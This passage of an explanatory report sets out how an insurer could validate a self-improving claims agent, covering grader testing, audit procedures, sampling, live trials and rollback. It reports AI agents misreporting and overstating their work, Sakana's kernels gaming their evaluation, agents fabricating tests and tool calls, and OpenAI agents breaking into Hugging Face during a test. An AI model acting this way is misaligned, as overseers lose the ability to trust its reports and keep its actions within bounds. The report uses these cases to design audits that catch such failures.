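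A single correlation also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a grader makes. A second grader, which compared the agent's actions with a list of expected ones, had a correlation of 0.67, almost the same as the model grader's. It passed 21% of the bad runs and failed 12% of the good ones, while the model grader passed 10% of the bad runs and failed 21% of the good ones. A firm that worries more about accepting a harmful change than about missing an improvement would probably prefer the model grader.

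### The grader that always gave the same score

Uniphore also had a grader that had stopped working, but people assumed it was working because it always returned a score. The grader was a model that scored training examples for diversity before the company retrained another model. It was instructed to lower the score if too many examples came from the same source task.

Wang and Qi tested a grader on sets of examples that differed only in how evenly they were spread across source tasks. Using three source tasks, they raised the most common task's share of the examples from 33% to 83%, and the grader returned 0.250 in all 40 runs. Of 37 configurations of the grader and its inputs, nine gave the same score at all four levels of imbalance, and none produced an error message.

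All nine used Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested. Haiku also ran 33 of the 37 configurations, so that count alone is weak evidence, but the two larger models responded to the imbalance when given the same inputs. Haiku also responded when the examples came from six source tasks instead of three. A grader that works in one setting can therefore miss a problem in a very similar one.

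An evaluator can expose this fault by removing the property the grader is supposed to judge, running the grader again and checking whether the score changes. When Wang and Qi deleted every mention of imbalance from the prompt, the score was still 0.250. Their test took only 40 calls to the model. The insurer could test the supplier's grader in the same way by hiding the agent's decision and leaving the rest of the file unchanged. It could also replace correct decisions with their opposites, and a grader that still passed them would not be judging the decision.

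A more precise instruction fixed Uniphore's grader by capping the score at 0.10 whenever one source task supplied more than half of the examples. The grader applied the cap in all 30 runs, whereas with the old wording it had never scored the same inputs that low. Wang and Qi also found that some settings they relied on had no effect. For example, Uniphore's own network software had been dropping the instruction to answer in a fixed format.

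### Graders that favour their own answers

A model grader can respond to the right property and still favor its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) asked language models to rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer higher than outside models ranked that same answer. This comparison matters because a model that most often picks its own answer as the best may be right. Telling the models who had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. Removing the written marking criteria did not weaken the bias.

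Graders that favour their own output can also favour output from related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that can interpret images and found that all of them favoured their own output, though GPT-4o did so only weakly. In nine of twelve pairings of Qwen models, one model favoured the other. Most of the models tested are now old. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of model graders, cites evidence that graders also favour models that behave like them, regardless of who developed those models.

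This matters to the insurer because the new version runs on a newer base model. If the supplier builds its grader on that model too, any preference the grader has for output from its own model family will raise the new version's score but not the old one's, and the difference will look like improvement. Using a grader from another developer reduces this risk but does not remove it, because different models can share errors, as they did when grading stored memories.

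Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a public example of a company rating its own models' work. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude models perform, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the share of work Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

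A constant bias in the ratings would not by itself produce a rise from under 1% to 26%. A change in where the graders draw the line between levels is a bigger worry. By August, more than 90% of the work was at or above the level just below "leads", where Claude does large pieces of a task under close direction. If the graders became slightly more willing to call such work "leads", many tasks could move up a level at once. The index also measures who does the work, not how good it is, so it cannot show that Claude's research has improved.

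Ratings of the work by Anthropic's staff might not be conclusive. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey on the use of its models provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. A better check would give outside raters a mix of February and August tasks with the dates removed, along with a record of how often a person had to step in. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators, whose work would include monitoring key metrics.

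### When a grader is good enough

No single correlation marks the point at which a grader becomes reliable. In Wang and Qi's experiments, graders began to choose worse changes when their correlation fell below a threshold that ranged from 0.41 to 0.56, depending on how many runs the researchers averaged. The link between weak graders and bad choices was also uncertain, because the 20 test tasks were too few to rule out chance.

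They also suggest limiting the rate of wrong passes, because these let harmful changes through. Showing with 95% confidence that a grader wrongly passes no more than 5% of bad answers requires it to fail about 59 separate bad answers in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The result holds only for the model, prompt and settings tested, so changing any of them calls for a new check.

A grader that compares two versions must also treat them alike. Let a be the version's true accuracy, α the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, and φ the share of right answers that it fails. The version's measured score is then

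a × (1 − φ) + (1 − a) × α

If the grader's error rates, α and φ, are the same for both versions, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by (1 − α − φ). For Uniphore's model grader, that factor is 0.69, so a true gain of 3 points would appear as 2.1. Equal error rates shrink a gain but cannot create one. If the grader is more lenient with the new version, however, the scores can show a gain where none exists.

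The insurer sets a 5% limit on wrong passes and tries the supplier's grader on the 600 claims from the first sealed test, which it no longer needs for acceptance decisions.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, according to the handlers | 486 | 504 |
| Right decisions that the grader failed | 30 | 29 |
| Wrong decisions that the grader passed | 8 | 12 |
| Score from the grader | 464, or 77.3% | 487, or 81.2% |

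The grader raises the measured gain from 3.0 points to 3.8, even though it matches the handlers' final answer on more than 93% of decisions for each version. The handlers agreed with each other on 92% of claims in the second test. The gain rises mainly because the grader wrongly passes 12.5% of the new version's mistakes and only 7.0% of the old version's, and both rates are above the limit. The difference between them could be chance, but the insurer cannot rule out that the grader is biased towards the new version.

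The supplier may use the grader to look for failures while it develops the next version. Handlers will continue to decide the sealed claims.

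## Checking the report against the records

Sealed tests measure how well the new version decides claims. The agent's monthly report also describes completed work: the agent learned from 12,000 past cases, and a test produced a score of 89%. The insurer can check those statements only against records made at the time.

### How accurately agents describe their own work

An AI system overclaims when it reports work that its own records show it did not do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured overclaiming with a set of tests called OverclaimBench. They asked agents built on twelve models to review a collection of files, write a one-page brief and state how they had scoped the review. The five tasks included a security audit of 100 code files and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Every collection fit in the model's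 working context, so the agents could have read all of it.

The agent left at least one file unopened in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). The briefs from those runs fell into three groups.

| What the brief told the reader | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The review was complete | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| The review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

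So 80.4% of the incomplete reviews misled the reader. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Under a lenient criterion, an agent got credit for opening a whole file if the model received even one line unique to that file, including through a keyword search. Only 19.3% of runs covered every such line.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that something might be missing.

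More thorough work did not make the reports more honest. In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring the agent to split the work among helper agents raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

The insurer shouldn't expect the same rates from its own agent. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, and made them demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results worse. But nobody told the agents to lie or pressured them, and the problem appeared in every model tested.

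Reports from everyday work contain similar errors. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports that coding agents gave software developers with the logs of the work. In 162 of them (37.24%), at least one statement contradicted the log or claimed more than the log supported. The developers had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

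To classify agents' errors, the same team examined 339 other statements that an agent had withdrawn or corrected after a developer challenged them. The examples below apply the team's categories to the insurer. The shares add up to more than 100% because some statements had more than one fault.

| Type of error | Share | How it might look at the insurer | Record to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "The new version handles storm claims" | Which storm claims the test included, and the results |
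| Misreported observation | 13.3% | "Accuracy reached 89%" | The full results, including errors and missing answers |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | "Past cases caused the gain" | A test that separates the possible causes |
| Evidence from the wrong source | 8.3% | "The new version passed" | The version named in the test log |

Many of these statements accompanied real work. One agent submitted a software fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had tested the previous version. A reviewer who asked only whether a check had passed would have accepted the report.

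### Why a second model may not notice

Agents sometimes report results that never happened. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer about a $686 refund that is not in the database. Agents built on eight model families failed in 1,730 of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. They claimed success in 616 of those failures (36%), or about 6% of all conversations.

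Agents falsely reported success in almost half of their failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of their failures on telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This suggests that independent checking discourages false reports, although the telecoms tasks also differed in other ways. In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failures. That figure comes from older models and includes only agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure.

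Advani tested a safeguard in which another model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent succeeded. The test covered five models and several sets of instructions, one of which included the full task specification. The score was the probability that a grader would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader. No combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65. If staff reviewed the 10% of conversations that the best grader rated most suspicious, they would catch 13% of the false successes, compared with an expected 10% if they picked conversations at random. The graders tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success.

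A much simpler program, trained on the words in the conversations, caught 72% at the same rate of review. Half of its alarms were false, and it did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. To use such a program, the insurer would need labelled examples from its own claims.

Those graders date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can do better when they have the logs. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 409 reports together with the records of the work. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. When they had it check each statement for the types of error they had identified, it found 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The two studies used different tasks and definitions, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the newer model. The team also warns that its labels may share errors with the detector.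 The insurer could use such a tool to choose which statements to look up first, but would still need to look them up.

### The four audit procedures

Financial auditors face a similar problem when a company's managers tell them its controls work. AS 2201, the American standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually produce, from least to most.

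| Procedure | What the auditor does | At the insurer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the people responsible | Asks the supplier whether only the memory changed | A mistaken or dishonest answer |
| Observation | Watches the work | Watches the validators run a batch of claims | Anything that happens at other times |
| Inspection | Examines records | Reads which base model the log names | Missing or false records |
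| Re-performance | Repeats the work independently | Runs both versions again and recalculates the gain | Faults in the test itself |

Under the standard, inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control works. The person answering may have made the original mistake or may gain from the conclusion, and a false answer can sound like a true one. The supplier confirmed to the insurer in writing that only the memory had changed, but the base model had changed too. Inquiry is still useful for finding records and explaining odd results.

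Asking the agent is an even weaker check, because the model that wrote the report also writes the answer. The briefs in OverclaimBench were themselves answers to a question about how the agent had scoped its review.

Inspecting the records can show that an agent did not open a file, but not that it checked the file properly. The OverclaimBench agents failed to report a planted defect 17% of the time even when the model had received all the evidence for it. In a follow-up, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. A log would show that the model had received the proof, but someone would have to check the proof again to find the fault.

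### Re-performing a published result

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write and repeatedly improve kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) compares its kernels with the standard operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It reports a median speed 1.34 times that of PyTorch across 250 tasks, and speeds of 381 and 147 times PyTorch's on two operations. Lange, Prasad and colleagues also published about 30,000 kernels in an archive they described as "verified".

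The kernels were public, so other people could run them, but they could not reproduce the reported speeds. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes a statement in which Sakana AI apologised and acknowledged that the system had exploited weaknesses in the evaluation.

In *EvoEngineer*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) at City University of Hong Kong later tested the released kernels for single operations, the simplest of the tasks. They also rebuilt the method from its published description and ran it with a corrected evaluation.

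| | Sakana's report | Released kernels, retested | Rebuilt method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median speed compared with PyTorch | 1.13 times | 0.82 times | 1.10 times |
| Tasks on which the kernel beat PyTorch | 63 | 22 | 49 |

The typical released kernel was therefore slower than the code it was meant to replace. The size of the drop is uncertain. The team describes Sakana's figures as not comparable with its own, because Sakana had not published the script that produced them and the team had to guess which version of Nvidia's CUDA software to use. The rebuilt method did produce faster kernels, so the idea had some merit even though the team's tests did not support the reported results. An insurer that repeats a supplier's test should decide whether it wants to check one result or the method that produced it.

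Sakana's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), introduced a stricter benchmark that tests kernels under varied conditions. The original announcement's web address now leads to that paper's abstract, so a buyer should save a dated copy of any claim it intends to check.

It is possible to detect some false results before anyone repeats the test. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) estimates the shortest time in which the hardware could do the required work, and flags any kernel that finishes more than 10% faster. This check doesn't require knowing how a system might cheat, but it does rely on the estimate, which came from a language model in that study.

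The insurer can make a similar check on claim files. If a file contains 40,000 tokens and the log shows that the model received 6,000 in total, the agent cannot have read the whole file. It may have had a good reason to read only part, but a report that it "reviewed all documents" would be false.

### Tracing the 89% to its source

The sealed tests have already shown that 89% was too high. The validators still trace the figure back to the records, because next month's figure will come from the same process.

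1. **Summary.** The supplier's spreadsheet shows 178 correct decisions out of 200 for the new version and 167 out of 206 for the old one. The totals should be the same.
2. **Run logs.** Both versions received the same 206 claims. The new version ran out of time on six, and the spreadsheet leaves them out.
3. **Exact versions.** The logs name a different base model for each version. Had the validators seen this at the start, they would have known about the change before they removed the notes. The notes file is also labelled as the eleventh of 16 candidates.
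4. **Raw cases.** The six missing claims have unusually long files, and the new version had to consult its notes within the same time limit. The validators then mark the saved answers again and get the same counts of correct decisions.

The claim form counts a missing answer as wrong, which changes the result.

- New version: 178 ÷ 206 = 86.4%
- Old version: 167 ÷ 206 = 81.1%
- Gain: 11 ÷ 206 = 5.3 points

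The supplier had also picked the best of 16 sets of notes. Under the assumptions used earlier for the winner's curse, this inflates the reported gain by about 2.5 points. Subtracting that leaves 2.8 points, close to the 3.0 points in the sealed tests. The match is partly luck, because a gain measured on 206 claims has a standard error of about 2.7 points if 15% of the claims changed, as in the second sealed test.

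The validators would not have found the six missing claims by checking only the 200 in the spreadsheet. They also have to start from the list of claims sent to the agent and look for a result for each one. The same check supports part of the supplier's explanation, because the log contains text from all 12,000 past cases, so the agent did at least open them.

### Records to arrange before the test

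Nobody can recreate most of these records afterwards, so the contract should require the supplier to keep them from the start, and the insurer should keep the same records of its own tests:

- a complete copy of each version, with the exact name of the base model and its settings
- a list of every claim sent to the agent, with a reason for each exclusion
- for every run, the text that reached the model, each tool call and its result, the answer, the time and any error
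- all failed, repeated and discarded runs, and the score of every candidate version
- the reference answers, with who gave them and when
- the grader's version and its verdict on each claim
- the program that turned those verdicts into the reported figure
- every change to the claim form or the acceptance rule, with its date and reason

Suppliers are most likely to throw away the records of failed and discarded runs. Without them, the insurer can't tell whether the reported version was the only one or the best of 16, or whether crashes were left out of the total.

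The agent, the loop that improves it, the engineers who built the change, and anyone whose pay depends on the result should all be unable to change these records. The software around the agent should write the log, because agents can produce false records, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did when they fabricated tests. Smyth and colleagues cite a more serious case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR later examined about 1,300 transcripts from the incident and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96.

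The insurer's records system should allow new entries but no edits or deletions, and someone outside the project should administer it. The supplier can also send the insurer a hash of each file on the day it creates the file. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code. If the file still produces the same code months later, it almost certainly hasn't changed. A matching hash doesn't show that the contents were true when the file was created.

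### How many records to check

A program can search every log for a missing answer or the wrong base model. Other checks need a person to read the file, so the insurer does those on a sample. The validators want to know whether the outcomes the agent learned from match the insurer's own files. They decide they can tolerate errors in fewer than 5% of the 12,000 past cases.

As with the grader's wrong passes, if the validators check 59 random cases and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all cases are wrong. They need a larger sample if they want to allow an error or two or set a stricter limit.

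| Errors found in the sample | To show fewer than 10% wrong | Fewer than 5% | Fewer than 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The size of the full set hardly matters when it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of 59 would also be enough for 100,000 cases. The calculation assumes that the validators have a complete list and pick from it at random. Taking 59 cases from one afternoon would not work, because they might all share the same fault or all happen to avoid it. The supplier also must not be able to correct the selected records before the check.

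The figure of 59 clean cases also holds only if the person checking notices every error. If she catches only 80% of them, the validators need 74.

Records that are good but not perfect can easily fail a check of 59 sampled cases. If 2% of all the cases are wrong, which is well within the limit, the sample still has a 70% chance of including at least one of them. Validators who expect a few errors should choose a larger sample at the start and decide how many errors they will allow.

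In the insurer's sample, 58 of 59 cases match. In the other case, the agent's copy shows a refusal, but the insurer's file shows that the customer appealed and the insurer paid. With one error in 59, the validators can say only that fewer than about 7.8% of the cases are wrong. The limit is 5%, so the sample has failed.

The validators can't replace the case with another one, or check 34 more and treat the total as a planned sample of 93. The extra checks would give the records a second chance to pass, and records with exactly 5% errors would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. They can look for the cause, though. The supplier had copied the claims before some customers' appeals were over, so the validators search the insurer's appeals register for every case with the same problem and find 312 of the 12,000, or 2.6%.

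To look for other kinds of error, they draw a new sample of 59 from the remaining 11,688 cases and find no errors. Even if the total error rate is below 5%, all 312 known errors are refusals that the insurer later reversed, so they could teach the agent to refuse valid claims. The supplier has to correct those outcomes and have the agent rewrite any notes that relied on them. That will create another new version, which the sealed tests of the current one will not cover.

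## Confirming the improvement in live use

The sealed claims had all closed, so their files contained every document that eventually arrived, including invoices and surveyors' reports. In live use, the agent often has to decide before those documents arrive. Customers also react to its decisions, and someone whose claim it queries may send better photographs, give up or complain. A faster agent may simply lengthen the queue of referrals waiting for a handler. A test on closed files captures none of this, so any gain it shows may shrink or vanish in live use.

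The supplier has corrected the 312 wrong outcomes and had the agent rewrite its notes. The old version stays in service until the corrected one passes a sealed test. Meanwhile, the validators can try the corrected version on live claims, because their first step doesn't affect customers.

### Running the new version silently

In a silent run, both versions receive every live claim at the same moment, with the same documents. The old version's decision goes to the customer, and the new version's goes into a log. The validators also have to disconnect the new version from the payment and letter-writing software, or the insurer could pay a claim twice.

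About 6,150 claims would arrive in eight weeks, far too many for two senior handlers to decide. As in the sealed tests, the gain depends only on the claims where the versions differ, so the handlers need to decide only those. If the versions differ on about 15% of claims, as the second sealed test suggests, the handlers would have roughly 920 to decide, and the 95% interval for the gain would extend about one percentage point either side of the estimate. The validators can mix in some claims on which the versions agreed, to estimate how often both are wrong.

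A silent run also exposes practical faults, such as missing documents and decisions that take too long. It can't show what customers would have done. If the new version asks for a plumber's report, nobody sends one, so the log doesn't show what the agent would have decided after reading it.

### Giving the new version a random share

Once a new version has passed the sealed test, the insurer can let it decide some real claims. Software assigns each claim to the old or new version at random, as Cursor did with its users. Apart from the version used, the two groups of claims then differ only by chance, even in ways nobody recorded. If claims handlers chose instead, they might send the new version the easy claims.

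Some details can spoil the comparison:

- Every claim from the same incident should go to the same version.
- The two versions need separate memories, or the old one will pick up notes from the new one's cases.
- A claim counts towards the version that the lot chose, even if a handler later moved it. Otherwise handlers could improve a version's results by taking its hardest claims away.

The share of claims sent to the new version also affects how long the trial takes. Suppose the insurer excludes injury claims, leaving 38,000 a year, and counts how often it reverses a decision within six months. If it reverses 6% of the old version's decisions and splits claims evenly between the versions, it needs about 16,300 claims, or five months' worth, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%. If the new version gets only a tenth of the claims, the trial needs about 42,000 and takes 13 months. A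 small share exposes fewer customers to a bad version, but the insurer needs longer to measure the gain. It could send the new version 5% of claims for a few weeks to catch serious faults, then raise the share to half.

After the trial, a tenth of claims should stay on the old version for perhaps another year, because the new version's improvement may not last. For example, a note that one repair firm always quotes without tax will cause errors once the firm starts including tax. If results worsen in both groups, the claims have probably become harder, but if they worsen only in the new version's group, the new version has deteriorated. The supplier has to agree to keep the old base model available during the comparison, and the insurer should set an end date, because customers whose claims stay on the old version may be getting worse decisions.

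The insurer also has to look for harm outside the agent's own work. A version that refers more claims may make fewer mistakes but overload the handlers, so the trial should track their backlog, complaints and the total cost of each claim.

### Activity and results

In its monthly report, the agent highlights that it has read 12,000 past cases. A supplier might add the number of notes written or claims processed per hour. These figures measure activity, but the insurer and its customers need results, such as correct, prompt payments.

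The two can move very differently. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimated the effect of three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

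| Measure | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. If extra code can't replace that work, releases can increase only so much, however much code is written. In the four app marketplaces the researchers also examined, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The researchers can't tell from the data whether the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet. The study also leaves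 out most software that companies write for their own use, so its figures may not apply to that software.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If each line is as good as before, he estimates from his models that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

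According to MIT Sloan, Demirer advises firms to look for places where people spend too much time. If the insurer's customers are mostly waiting for handlers to review referrals, a faster agent won't get them paid any sooner.

### Developers who felt faster

A well-known trial gives the board reason to measure whether the new version saves time, rather than rely on the word of handlers who like it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them roughly a fifth faster, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

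That result is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without it. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The tasks on which AI would have helped most were probably missing, so the true speed-up may well have been larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too.

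METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Faster work can add little value, for example when someone saves hours on a dashboard that was hardly worth building. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check public output for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

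The insurer can avoid the follow-up trial's main problem by drawing the lot only after a claim has entered the system, so that handlers can't withhold claims. Handlers' opinions of the new version may point to faults that the figures miss, but should not count as a measurement of time saved.

### Where random assignment is unlawful or unsafe

The law, a regulator or a contract may forbid the insurer from treating similar customers differently at random, and a wrongful refusal on an injury claim may be too harmful to risk. For injury claims, the insurer could extend the silent run and have handlers make every decision. To test later whether the agent helps, it could show handlers the agent's recommendation on a random half of the claims. That still treats customers differently, so it needs its own legal check.

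If the objection is to permanent differences in treatment, a staggered launch may be acceptable. Every region eventually gets the new version, in random order. The comparison is weaker because the insurer has only a few regions to compare, and one bad storm can distort the results.

Without any random element, the insurer has to construct a comparison group. Demirer's team matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. They couldn't use current developers without the tool on record, because many were probably using AI privately. The team then checked its method in ways that an insurer could copy:

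- It confirmed that the two groups had been following the same trend before the change.
- It applied the method to coding tools without AI, as a placebo test. If the insurer's method showed that a new letterhead had made decisions more accurate, the method would be at fault.
- It compared its estimate for autocomplete with the results of field experiments.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports three experiments in which companies gave a random subset of their developers a coding assistant during ordinary business. Across all 4,867 developers, the tool raised completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Even a large randomised trial can therefore leave the size of an improvement uncertain. A matched comparison has a further weakness, because it can balance the groups only on characteristics that were recorded.

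### Outcomes that nobody sees

Live results can mislead even a careful insurer, because a system's decisions determine which results exist. For example, a lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 840 would repay and 160 would default. The old version approves 800 applicants, and the new, stricter version approves 500. The lender measures accuracy as the share of approved loans that borrowers repay.

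| | Old version | New version | Can the lender see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 720 | 475 | Yes |
| Approved and defaulted | 80 | 25 | Yes |
| Refused but would have repaid | 120 | 365 | No |
| Refused and would have defaulted | 80 | 135 | No |
| Measured accuracy | 90% | 95% | Yes |
| Correct decisions on all 1,000 | 80% | 61% | No |

Measured accuracy rises by 5 points, while the share of correct decisions falls by 19 points. The new version wrongly refuses three times as many people as before, and none of them appear in the lender's results.

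The lender might still prefer the new version, since a default usually costs more than a good loan earns. The new version avoids 55 defaults but gives up 245 good loans, so it is more profitable if a default costs more than about 4.5 times the profit on a good loan. A lender that assigned applicants to the two versions at random could work this out by comparing repaid and defaulted loans per 1,000 applicants. A lender that switched everyone to the new version and counted only approved loans would see only the improvement from 90% to 95%.

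To estimate how many of the 500 refused applicants would have repaid, the lender could approve a random 50 of them. If 37 repay, the estimate is about 370 of the 500, with a 95% interval from roughly 310 to 430. The other 13 would default, at the lender's expense. A default also harms the borrower, so the lender should leave out anyone who plainly can't afford the loan, and the estimate then doesn't cover those people.

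The insurer's reversal rate has a similar flaw. Customers appeal against refusals, but few complain that the insurer paid them too much. A version that paid more doubtful claims would face fewer appeals and look more accurate. Handlers therefore need to review a random sample of both payments and refusals from each group.

### How the loop feeds itself

The problem grows when a system learns from the results of its own decisions. In the original demonstration, Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed Oakland's drug-crime records into the algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold software for predicting where crime would occur. According to HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. Police had recorded most of the earlier drug crimes there, although public health data suggested that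 drug use was much more widespread. Officers sent back to the same streets would record more crime, and the new records would appear to confirm the prediction.

The study was a simulation. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use predictions the software had made for a police force. PredPol told Mic that it does not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce those laws selectively.

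Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics. In their simplest model, one officer visits either district A or district B each day, and the chance of visiting a district equals its share of the crimes recorded so far. The officer records crime only in the district visited. If A's share of the records is x, and a visit finds crime with probability λ_A in A and λ_B in B, then the chance that the next recorded crime comes from A is

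x × λ_A ÷ (x × λ_A + (1 − x) × λ_B)

If the crime rates are equal, this equals x, so the next record reflects the existing imbalance and the data never reveal that the districts are alike. Suppose instead that the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 52.4% of their time in B. If the two districts start with equal records, B supplies 52.4% of the next ones. That sends more patrols to B, where they produce more records, and in the long run every patrol goes to B.

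Crime reports from residents don't depend on patrols. Adding them to simulations with the Oakland data reduced the error but did not remove it. Ensign and colleagues suggest discarding records in proportion to how often police visit. If officers go to one district 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other district. The simulations then settled near the correct split. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which the researchers acknowledge is doubtful. It also can't help with cases that the system never samples, since a lender that refuses every self-employed applicant, for example, has no repayment records from that group to reweight.

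The same kind of loop could start next month if the agent writes new notes from claims it decided itself. To prevent this, the insurer can have handlers decide a random sample of claims without seeing the agent's answer, and let the agent learn only from those. The insurer should also record each claim's chance of being sampled, since the later weighting depends on it.

EU law will require something similar of high-risk systems. Under Article 15(4) of the AI Act, developers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures (European Commission, *Article 15*). For credit assessment, the duty applies from 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act will cover a high-risk system already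 in use before the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender with a self-improving model will need advice on whether the model's own updates could count as a significant design change.

### Undoing a change

A live trial needs a way to restore the old version if the new one turns out to be harmful. Wang and Qi tested two ways of undoing a change to an agent's prompt, again with airline customer-service tasks. They first ran the unchanged agent twice and got the same outcome on 95% of the 20 test tasks. Restoring a saved copy of the old prompt also gave the original outcome on 95%, so the restored agent behaved as it had before.

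They then hid the old prompt and had a model try to undo the last change, as a platform would have to if it had kept no copy. Three attempts gave the original outcome on 75%, 83% and 90% of the 30 training tasks, compared with 98% for the unchanged agent. The approval check rejected all three, so these figures show what would have happened if the platform had installed them. Still, telling a model to "reverse the last change" is a poor substitute for keeping a copy.

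Even an exact rollback doesn't undo the decisions the new version has already made. Wang and Qi deployed three approved changes on 50 tasks, and each altered the outcome on 24% to 28% of them. Two runs of the unchanged agent differed on 8%, so the changes altered about 17% of outcomes beyond normal variation. Across the three changes, 20 outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass. The average score barely moved, so a team watching only the average would have missed nearly all of these differences.

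Wang and Qi conclude from these results that a change may go live without human sign-off only if the platform has kept the old version, so that undoing the change needs no new approval, and has measured the strength of the grader that approves changes and found it sufficient. If either condition isn't met, the platform refuses the change and records why. A strong grader can't make up for a missing copy, because its occasional mistakes would be permanent. On Uniphore's platform, changes to prompts, tools and skills can go live without sign-off under this rule. Changes to weights still need a person's approval even though the platform keeps the old weights, because the grader for them can fail without warning.

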